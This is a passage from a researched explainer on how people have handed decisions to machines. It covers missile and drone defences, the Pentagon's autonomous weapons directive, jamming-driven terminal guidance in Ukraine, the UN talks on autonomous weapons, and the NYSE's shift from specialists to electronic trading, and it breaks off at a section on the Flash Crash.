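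In the same conflict, Iron Dome shot down a Skylark, a small Israeli reconnaissance drone. The military confirmed this, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone* reports that the operators had mistaken the drone for a hostile aircraft. Separately, it reports that the battery guarding the city of Ashkelon malfunctioned and let rockets through.

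Israeli defences later brought down several more Skylarks near the Lebanese border, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis*. In May 2024 a US Marine officer, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, said that 40% of the drones Israel shot down were its own. Trevithick (2024), in *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones*, notes that Pruden did not say where or over what period. Pruden was talking about front-line troops who shoot at any small drone they cannot immediately identify, so his figure does not measure Iron Dome's error rate.

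Drones remove much of the advantage these defences had in identifying targets. A shell follows a predictable arc that can be traced back to its firing point, but a drone can turn or circle, and many drones are too small to carry the IFF equipment that larger aircraft use. Yet Israel increasingly relies on Iron Dome against them. The Israel Ministry of Defense reported in *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* that upgrades to Iron Dome and another system, together with the rest of the country's defences, stopped more than 99% of Iranian drones in the June 2025 war. In June 2026 the ministry announced that a further upgrade had passed tests against rockets, cruise missiles and drones.

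Zitun reports in *Planes 'slightly rerouted' to avoid being hit* that Israel moved flights at Ben Gurion Airport off their usual routes during the November 2012 fighting to protect them. Operators therefore did not have to look for airliners in the few seconds before a launch. People on the ground were still at some risk, and a fragment of an interceptor set a car on fire in the city of Holon.

### Active protection on vehicles

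A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 250 metres per second, fired from 100 metres away, arrives in 0.4 seconds. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. That would leave 0.15 seconds for the radar, the computer and the interceptor, with no time to judge anything. An operator would have 15 seconds to decide only if the attacker fired from 3,750 metres away, several times the weapon's range.

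A guided anti-tank missile flying at the same speed from 2.5 km takes 10 seconds, so a crew that saw the launch might have time to approve a response. But a tank that needed approval for every shot would still be unable to stop a grenade launched from the next street.

The Soviet Union was the first to field an active protection system for tanks, fitting one called Drozd to some T-55s in the early 1980s. Its radars scanned the area ahead of the tank, and it fired small rockets that burst into fragments in front of the incoming weapon. It reacted only to objects moving at roughly 70 to 700 metres per second, which ruled out birds, thrown stones and most rifle bullets. The fragments endangered any infantry near the tank. Arena, which Russia displayed in the 1990s, covered more directions and did not fire at objects that were going to miss, but the army did not adopt it widely at the time.

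Israel began fitting its Merkava tanks with Trophy, made by Rafael, around 2009. Radar panels cover all sides of the tank, and a computer works out whether an incoming projectile will hit it. If so, a launcher fires a tight burst of metal at the projectile. Trophy made its first interception in combat near Gaza on 1 March 2011. Iron Fist, a rival Israeli system, destroys or deflects the projectile mainly by blast, to reduce the danger from flying fragments.

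With these systems, a human is out of the loop for each interception, as with an airbag. People still make decisions that affect it, but they make them earlier:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which speeds, sizes and paths count as a threat | Designers | Before the vehicle enters service |
| Which directions the system may fire in | Commander or crew | Before moving off |
| Whether the system is on | Crew | Before and during a mission |
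| How far infantry stay from the vehicle | Infantry and vehicle commanders | Throughout the mission |

The last two decisions affect each other. Infantry protect a tank in a town by keeping attackers away from it, but they have to stay away from the tank themselves while the system is on. Switching it off lets them come closer but leaves the tank exposed. A commander can make that choice before entering a street, but not after someone has fired.

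The threat criteria involve a trade-off similar to Iron Dome's sensitivity setting. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on Israeli tanks. A grenade dropped from 100 metres lands at about 44 metres per second, which is below Drozd's reported minimum. A lower limit would catch the grenade, but the system would also fire at more birds and debris, scattering fragments near the vehicle each time. Israel does not publish Trophy's limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether they explain any particular loss.

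The US Army began equipping Abrams tanks with Trophy in the late 2010s and chose Iron Fist for some of its Bradley fighting vehicles. Germany ordered Trophy for Leopard 2 tanks in 2021, Britain selected it for the Challenger 3, and the Netherlands chose Iron Fist for its CV90s. The manufacturers of both systems now advertise versions that can engage drones.

### Why there was little objection

Campaigners against autonomous weapons mostly worry about machines that choose people to kill, whereas these systems choose munitions. Firing at a false alarm usually just wastes ammunition. The attacker starts each engagement by launching something, and the defence responds at short range. The US rules on autonomous weapons exempt many such defences from their strictest review.

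A case in Work's history of American weapons suggests how much a weapon's reach affects the Pentagon's willingness to let it fire automatically. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any it recognised. The tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. The Pentagon did accept automatic fire from Phalanx, which has a much shorter reach.

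Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) argue that the law of war should encourage systems like Iron Dome because they serve its main purpose, protecting civilians. They concede that deploying such systems can lead to more rocket fire. They also note that the law usually aims to protect the other side's people, whereas Iron Dome protects the people of the state using it.

These systems are meant to strike only munitions, but they can also harm people, which weakens the argument that they are safe because of what they target. An accurate interception can hurt the driver of a car in Holon or a soldier walking beside a tank, and the F-15's crew nearly died because Iron Dome targeted their aircraft by mistake. These risks grow with range. An active protection system mainly endangers people close to the vehicle, whom soldiers can often keep clear, but Iron Dome fires into airspace that fighters and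 airliners also use. Its operators therefore have more to check before firing, and they also have more time to check it than a tank crew does.

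## US rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the drone war in Ukraine

The US exemption for short-range defences is part of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. Neither version requires a person to approve each shot. A commander may use a weapon that fires by itself if its designers, testers and senior officials have met certain conditions beforehand.

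### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current directive, requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no measure of what is appropriate. If an officer studies the air traffic around a ship, decides that nothing friendly will come near for an hour and switches the guns to automatic, the officer has exercised judgment, even though nobody will approve any particular shot.

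Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop, so the human is on the loop.

Other clauses deal with problems that the Patriot accidents exposed. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and must keep reviewing that training so that crews understand a system's limits. Displays must make clear which actions the machine will take and which it leaves to the operator. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for more input.

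New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the department's research chief for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. The officials can refuse approval, but the directive bans no type of weapon in advance. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

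### An exemption that fitted existing weapons

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, most importantly operator-supervised systems that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems may fire automatically only at "materiel" (equipment).

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot already met this description in 2012. The exemption therefore let the armed forces keep automatic modes they had adopted one system at a time, while new kinds of weapon received the extra scrutiny. A munition that searched for vehicles over a wide area, like the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System that the Pentagon had declined to field, would have needed the review.

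The restriction to equipment protects people less than it seems to. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, lists aircraft among the objects such a weapon may target, and aircraft usually have people inside. A Patriot battery that automatically fires at a Tornado it has misclassified as a missile is still targeting equipment, even with two airmen aboard.

### What changed in 2023

Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later compared the two versions line by line. An earlier amendment in May 2017 only updated titles and references, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

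| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Same words | None |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| Modified autonomous weapons | No explicit guidance on which changes matter | Substantial changes need a new review | Tighter |
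| Where the supervisors of exempt defences must be | With the weapon | Possibly elsewhere on a network | Looser |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |

The 2023 requirement to "provide sufficient confidence" is softer than the older "ensure", as Scharre says, but no testing programme could have met the older wording literally. If a weapon misidentifies a friendly aircraft with probability p on each flight, the chance that it makes no mistake in n test flights is (1 − p)^n. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3/p flights. In 2003, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. To be 95% sure that a new weapon did better, testers would need about 61,000 test flights without an error. The 2023 wording is more realistic, but officials must decide how much confidence is enough. The directive does tell the research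 chief to oversee the setting of minimum reliability thresholds.

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". That description fits the clause on human judgment better than it fits the exemptions. The 2012 version required people to be at the same place as an exempt weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new version allows remote supervision over a network, so the supervisor can intervene only while the connection works. Scharre also noticed that the exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. The original justification for firing automatically was that people had no time to decide, but these weapons can now be exempt without meeting that condition.

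### Why drones in Ukraine began to steer themselves

Radio jamming gave armies in Ukraine a different reason to hand part of an attack to a machine. Both sides use large numbers of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a soldier steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Each side jams the other's radio links, and the jamming gets worse as a drone nears its target.

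Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a jammer beside the target and the operator's transmitter have equal power and similar antennas, the jamming at the drone is stronger than the operator's commands by a factor of

(distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)².

If a jammer at the target transmits at the same power as an operator 10 km away, its signal at the drone is about 80 times stronger than the operator's when the drone is a kilometre from the target, and almost 10,000 times stronger at 100 metres. Radios can resist some jamming, for instance by hopping between frequencies, but hills, trees and buildings may also cut the video as the drone dives. The operator is therefore most likely to lose control in the last few hundred metres.

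Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this final stretch. The operator flies the drone by hand, finds a target on the screen and marks it. A small onboard computer then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it centred. If the link fails, the drone continues to the target the operator marked.

Human operators in Ukraine are rarely too slow to guide an attack drone to its target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, and an operator with a working link can steer it all the way. The drones need software because of jamming, whereas ships under missile attack needed it because there was too little time for a person to respond. Speed matters more for drones that shoot down other drones.

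A human is still in the loop in the sense that someone must mark a vehicle before the drone can attack. But once the drone loses its link, the operator can no longer turn it away in the final second on seeing a red cross or a child, and it will strike whatever the software is following. If the software loses track of a truck and locks on to a similar one nearby, the drone will attack a vehicle that nobody chose.

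Kateryna Bondar's study for the think tank CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs an average of five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. That implies a success rate of 20–40%, somewhat higher than Bondar's starting figure of 10–20%.

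Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, which would compare drones with and without the software against similar targets, under similar jamming and with equally skilled crews. The units that get new equipment first may also be the best ones, and manufacturers benefit from high estimates. The real gain could be well below Bondar's figures and still persuade commanders who are short of drones and pilots to use the software.

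Russia has developed similar guidance. From 2023, video from its Lancet, a munition that circles before it dives, appeared to show automatic target tracking. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. That would remove the human choice that terminal guidance preserves. However, the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it is not evidence of how often the drone found the right target.

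Both armies also found a way to defeat jamming while keeping the operator in control. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukrainian units followed. Jammers cannot interrupt the signal in a cable, so the operator can steer until impact. The spool is heavy and the cable can snag or break, which limits its use. But its rapid spread on both sides is good evidence that the armies' problem was losing the link to the operator, since a cable would not help if the operator were too slow.

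### How the American rules would classify these drones

Neither Ukraine nor Russia has to follow an American directive, but applying it to their drones shows where it draws its lines.

| Type of drone | Who picks the target | If the link fails | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand to impact, by radio or cable | Operator | The attack usually fails | Probably outside it, as a manually guided munition |
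| Terminal guidance after an operator marks the target | Operator | The drone continues | Semi-autonomous, no senior review |
| Software searches for targets | Software | The drone continues | Autonomous, senior review |

The difference between the last two types can be a matter of software. Scharre points out that since 2023 a weapon with any autonomous mode has not qualified for the semi-autonomous exemption from review. A drone that could choose its own targets would therefore need approval even if its crews always marked them by hand. The directive also counts an autonomous version of an existing non-autonomous weapon as a new weapon, so an update that let an ordinary guided drone search for targets would have to go to the senior officials, at least on paper.

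### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post article, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by the start of December. The Congressional Research Service's primer, in a copy from June 2026, lists January 2023 as the latest update, so there was no revision in 2025 either. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force.

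The memorandum gives some idea of the direction. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the adoption of AI. He also wanted military AI to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as meaning that a system can be monitored and corrected as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. Under the clause on the directive, AI systems should respect the chain of command, but the clause doesn't specify what a person must decide.

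In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new guidance on choosing targets. Bloomberg reviewed the guidance, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance says humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

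A Pentagon official responded that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. But Phalanx selects and strikes targets autonomously when it is in automatic mode. The official's statement can be true only if older automatic systems like Phalanx do not count as AI or their shots do not count as critical decisions.

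The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered use. The office that teaches those tenets, which was best placed to apply the safeguards, had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons. But the 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI, and it relies on people like these officials and staff to ensure that it is.

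Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and giving each weapon its own operator would be expensive.

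### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 memorandum also followed a dispute over whether an AI company could impose a stricter rule than the directive's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were too unreliable to power weapons without any human involvement. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and said fully autonomous ones might eventually be necessary.

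Hegseth's department insisted that its suppliers permit every lawful use. Officials also said they did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restriction would have blocked little that they wanted to do at the time, and the disagreement was mainly about who could set the limit. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders answer for military decisions, and that a company with a veto might use it during a war. Anthropic had reason to doubt that existing policy was enough, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons after a review, and the department can rewrite it.

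The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, and the company went to court. Trump's June memorandum then told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depended on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that observers largely saw the contract rule as a response to the Anthropic case. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

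The armed forces had meanwhile used Anthropic's chatbot in a way its restriction did not forbid. On the first day of the war with Iran, it helped them identify almost 1,000 targets, according to RTVI, citing the Post's article. One person checking 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. A larger staff would have more time, but RTVI does not report the size of the staff or how many suggestions they rejected. If people chose each strike, humans were in the loop, but their approval may have been nominal.

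Directive 3000.09 may not apply to software that combines sensor data and selects targets, because the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring it under the directive even if a person launches every missile.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent the first week of September 2026 on a draft set of rules. In about 15 hours on the last day, American and Russian diplomats deleted a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RTVI's summary of the Post. They also removed demands that the weapons be "predictable" and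 "reliable".

The Post noted that the deleted passages resembled Directive 3000.09. They are most alike on reliability, because the directive requires weapons to work as anticipated in realistic conditions. But the directive has never required a person to check each target, so on that point the American diplomats were refusing an international rule stricter than their own.

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according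 to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that, in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, had called for negotiations (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). A treaty negotiated in the General Assembly would not need everyone's consent, but it would bind only the states that joined it. Under the convention, the United States or Russia can still block a binding text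 in 2028.

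## How electronic trading replaced human traders

No American statute had required a person to approve each trade, so stock markets moved to machine decisions without an argument like the one diplomats had at the UN over whether a person must check a target before a weapon strikes it. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which still relied mainly on people on a trading floor, took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order. By October 2009 it took 0.7 seconds. Over the same period its share of trading in the companies listed on it fell from 79.1% to 25.1%. These figures come from *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

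### The specialist at his post

After the NYSE moved to continuous trading in 1871, its brokers struggled to follow many stocks at once. Some found they could make a living by standing in one place and handling orders for a single stock. These "specialists" remained at the centre of the exchange for more than a century (Traflet and Gruver, 2015, *The Quixotic Quest for Fairness*).

A customer's broker sent the order to the exchange floor, where a colleague carried it to the post for that stock. The specialist there matched the buyers offering the most with the sellers asking the least, and decided who took part in each trade and in what order. If buyers or sellers were missing, the exchange expected him to trade with his own firm's money, even at a loss, to prevent sudden price swings.

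For most of the NYSE's history, every trade had to go through a specialist, according to Traflet and Gruver. This was close to a human decision requirement, although the exchange had imposed it on itself. It also had some legal weight, because exchanges need SEC approval to change their rules. When the NYSE began executing orders automatically in 2000, it limited this to orders of up to 1,099 shares, so for a few years an actual rule kept people in the larger trades. But the exchange had written that limit and could ask the SEC to lift it.

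Many reformers had long wanted specialists to have less power, for reasons unrelated to speed. In the 1920s some specialists had helped to manipulate the stocks they handled. Studies in the 1960s found that in crises such as the one after President Kennedy's assassination, some specialists had protected themselves instead of steadying prices, or had run short of money. There was another specialist scandal in 2003. Traflet and Gruver argue that the SEC had come to trust technology more than the judgment of people who could profit from it.

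### Nasdaq, decimals and a change of owner

Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, had no central floor. Its dealers quoted prices on a computer network, and customers traded with the dealers. In the 1990s a scandal over dealers rigging their quotes led regulators to open the market to electronic communication networks, which matched buyers and sellers directly by computer. By 2010, according to the SEC, trading in Nasdaq stocks had been highly automated for more than a decade.

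Until 1997 American exchanges usually priced shares in eighths of a dollar. They moved to sixteenths and then, by April 2001, to cents. Dealers earn the gap between the buying and selling price, which on 1,000 shares comes to $125 if the gap is an eighth of a dollar and $10 if it is one cent. The change saved investors money but made it harder for firms to pay people to handle trades.

Until 2006, the NYSE belonged to its members, many of whom earned their living on the floor. That year it became a company with outside shareholders as part of its purchase of Archipelago, an electronic exchange. Managers who answered to shareholders had less reason to protect the floor than members whose jobs depended on it.

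### Regulation NMS and the ten-second quote

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the "national market system" that links American exchanges. Its central provision, Rule 611, prohibits "trade-throughs", which are trades executed on one market while another displays a better price. Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026) gives the example of an exchange displaying an offer to sell at $29.99, in which case another exchange cannot fill a buyer's order at $30.00 without first dealing with the cheaper offer.

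The NYSE floor had benefited from an earlier version of this protection. Exchanges then sent each other orders through a partly manual system that generally gave the receiving market up to 30 seconds to respond. When the floor displayed a better price, a faster market could have to wait for a person there to honour it.

Rule 611 protected only "automated quotations". The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) restates the definition. A market had to let traders mark orders "immediate or cancel". It then had to execute each such order against the displayed offer, cancel any unfilled part, report the result and update its display, all immediately and automatically. The SEC originally read "immediately" as ruling out any programmed delay.

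A specialist who paused to think could not meet that test. He could still offer shares at $29.99, but every other market could ignore his offer and trade at $30.00. An exchange that wanted to stop other markets from ignoring its prices had to execute trades without a person. In October 2006 the NYSE introduced its "hybrid market", which kept the floor but gave outsiders fully automatic access to its displayed prices.

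The SEC wanted markets to compete while ensuring that investors got the best displayed price, and nearly everyone who commented on the proposal agreed that protecting manual quotes was out of date. Because the rule protected only automated quotes, it put an exchange that relied on human handling at a disadvantage, although the SEC had not set out to abolish human traders.

| Trading in NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
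|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of volume (January 2005, October 2009) | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order (same months) | 10.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average trade size | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The NYSE lost most of its market share even though it had become about 14 times faster. Some of that trading probably moved to its sister exchange, NYSE Arca, which grew out of Archipelago and was handling 13.2% of all American share trading by September 2009. The rest went to competitors that were already automated and no longer had to wait for the NYSE's trading floor.

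By then, no trading floor could have handled the number of trades. If each trade took ten seconds of one person's attention, 2.9 million trades would occupy about 1,200 people for a full 6½-hour session, and 22.1 million would occupy about 9,400. Automation caused much of the growth in trades, because computers split large orders into small pieces. Going back to human approval would therefore have meant making larger trades as well as trading more slowly.

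The SEC called Regulation NMS an important impetus for the NYSE's change in 2006. Two decades later it still held that the rule had pushed markets towards automation, but conceded that they might have automated without it. That concession seems right, because Nasdaq had automated earlier and exchanges abroad had closed their floors without any such rule, Toronto in 1997 and Tokyo in 1999. Regulation NMS probably affected when and how fast the NYSE changed more than whether it would.

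### A price moves in Chicago

Once computers at the exchanges could execute an order in a millisecond, trading firms began competing to send orders first. The best-known contest involves a futures contract that trades on an exchange near Chicago and SPY, a fund whose shares trade on exchanges with computers in New Jersey. Both track the same index of 500 large American companies.

Suppose the futures price jumps. For a moment, SPY shares are still on sale in New Jersey at the old price, and anyone who buys them can expect to resell them for more almost at once. Several firms send buy orders, while the firms that posted the old offers try to cancel them. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so the first buyer takes the profit unless a cancellation arrives earlier.

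Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair using data timed to the millisecond. The two prices moved almost identically over a minute but were nearly uncorrelated over a millisecond, which left gaps for the fastest firms to exploit. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. On average, there were about 800 opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year.

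Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,200 km between the two sites, so by 2011 the typical opportunity lasted only about 3 milliseconds longer than that. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable that cost around $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links, which send signals through the air on a straighter path, were soon faster.

The researchers also found that the median profit per opportunity barely changed over those years. Firms that spent more on speed took profits from slower rivals but did not eliminate those profits. This is the main reason to think of the competition as a race and not as a market gradually correcting its own prices.

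Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races between firms to act first, using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they identified the losers as well as the winners, whereas records of completed trades show only the winners. There was about one race a minute for each of the 100 largest companies, and races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for around 20% of trading volume, and six firms were responsible for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

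| | Time | How many fit into a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Small order on the NYSE, January 2005 | 10.1 s | none |
| Small order on the NYSE, October 2009 | 0.7 s | none |
| Chicago–New Jersey opportunity, 2005 | 97 ms | 2 |
| Chicago–New Jersey opportunity, 2011 | 7 ms | 35 |
| Most common London race, 2015 | 5–10 µs | 25,000–50,000 |

Even in 2005 the typical trading opportunity lasted less than the quarter of a second a person needs to react, so all later gains in speed mattered only for competition between machines.

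The average London race was worth about half the smallest permitted price change. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that these races cost other traders about 0.005% of the value of what they traded, or 50p on a £10,000 order, and about $5 billion a year worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide total from one exchange in one period, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

An investor who buys shares to hold for years can ignore the races, take part in the other 80% of trading, and lose little, but a firm that makes its living by continuously offering to buy and sell can't do this with human traders. Each time the price moves, others race to trade on the firm's old offers, and a person who needs even a second to withdraw them will repeatedly sell too cheaply. The race therefore drove people out of the specialist's old job as well as the pursuit of quick profits.

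### What investors gained

Small investors now get a price in well under a second and pay far less to trade than they did when shares were priced in eighths of a dollar. An SEC commissioner predicted that decimal prices alone would save them about $1.5 billion a year. Commissions also fell, although that decline began in 1975, when the SEC ended fixed rates.

The effect of automation is difficult to separate from everything else that changed. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) tests it using a change at the NYSE, which in 2003 began updating its displayed prices automatically for one group of stocks at a time. This made trading by computer easier in some stocks before others. More trading by computer narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for shares in large companies, but the paper found no such clear gain for small ones.

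The hybrid market, which finally removed most human handling at the NYSE, seems to have made immediate trades slightly more expensive, at least at first. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality*, found that costs rose because those who posted offers faced more risk of dealing with someone better informed. They also found that prices became more accurate.

The speed races are not a reason to prefer the trading floor. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market design without races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, but they were comparing existing electronic trading with a better electronic design, not with the floor. The old specialist could also profit from seeing orders before others did. Investors who trade in very large amounts have the strongest complaint about electronic trading. The SEC now accepts that Rule 611 may have helped small orders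 while making large ones easier for fast traders to detect, because brokers have to split large orders across many exchanges.

### The plan to repeal Rule 611

The SEC held two public discussions of the rule in late 2025 and proposed to repeal it on 11 June 2026. Seventeen exchanges now trade American shares, up from eight in 2005, and the commission thinks the rule encouraged this by obliging brokers, in practice, to connect to every new one. It also thinks the rule contributed to a "latency arms race" (latency is the delay between an event and a system's response). Its chairman, Paul Atkins, voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005, when it passed three to two.

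Repeal would delete the legal terms "automated quotation" and "manual quotation", according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). This would remove the formal disadvantage for human handling. But manual quotes would still be unprotected, because no quotes would be protected, and brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms for their customers, considering speed among other factors. The SEC argues that markets are now so automated that they no longer need the rule.

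The race for speed would probably continue as well. London had no equivalent of Rule 611, yet it had about one race a minute in each large stock, and the rule has never covered futures in Chicago. The SEC may be right that the rule made the race worse by increasing the number of exchanges, but the rule is unlikely to have been the main cause.

An SEC official said in October that repeal was likely in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). Other changes to Regulation NMS are pending. The commission has postponed until November 2027 a reform that would let some shares trade in half-cent steps. On 20 November it proposed taking direct control of the central record of orders and trades that regulators use to reconstruct events (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). None of these measures would require a person to approve a trade.

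### What people still decide

Most investors still choose what to buy and sell. A pension fund manager who wants a million shares gives the order to a broker, whose software divides it into many small orders and spreads them over time and across exchanges. The manager may choose an "aggressive" program that trades quickly or a "passive" one that waits for good prices, but the software sets the time, the exchange and often the price of each small order.

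At a high-speed trading firm, people make their decisions further in advance. They design the strategies, choose the markets, set limits on how much the programs may buy or lose, and decide when to switch them off. In that respect they resemble the officers who preset the conditions for automatic fire on a warship.

The NYSE floor has survived on a small scale. In 2008 the exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who rely mainly on computers but still oversee the auctions that open and close each trading day. The exchange shut the floor in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and trading continued electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) found that dealing costs and price swings rose after the closure, most of all just before the end of the day, when floor traders are usually busiest. People still seem to add something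 in an auction, where there is time to weigh a large order and no advantage in responding first.

Elsewhere, the main thing a person can still do is stop a program that is already trading. In 2009, the markets completed about 4,700 trades in NYSE-listed stocks every five seconds, so even an alert supervisor could intervene only after many trades had gone through, as the Flash Crash of May 2010 showed.

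## The Flash Crash, Knight Capital and the controls that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two years later, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Regulators responded by requiring more automatic limits on trading computers, but did not require a person to approve each trade.

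### Selling 75,000 contracts

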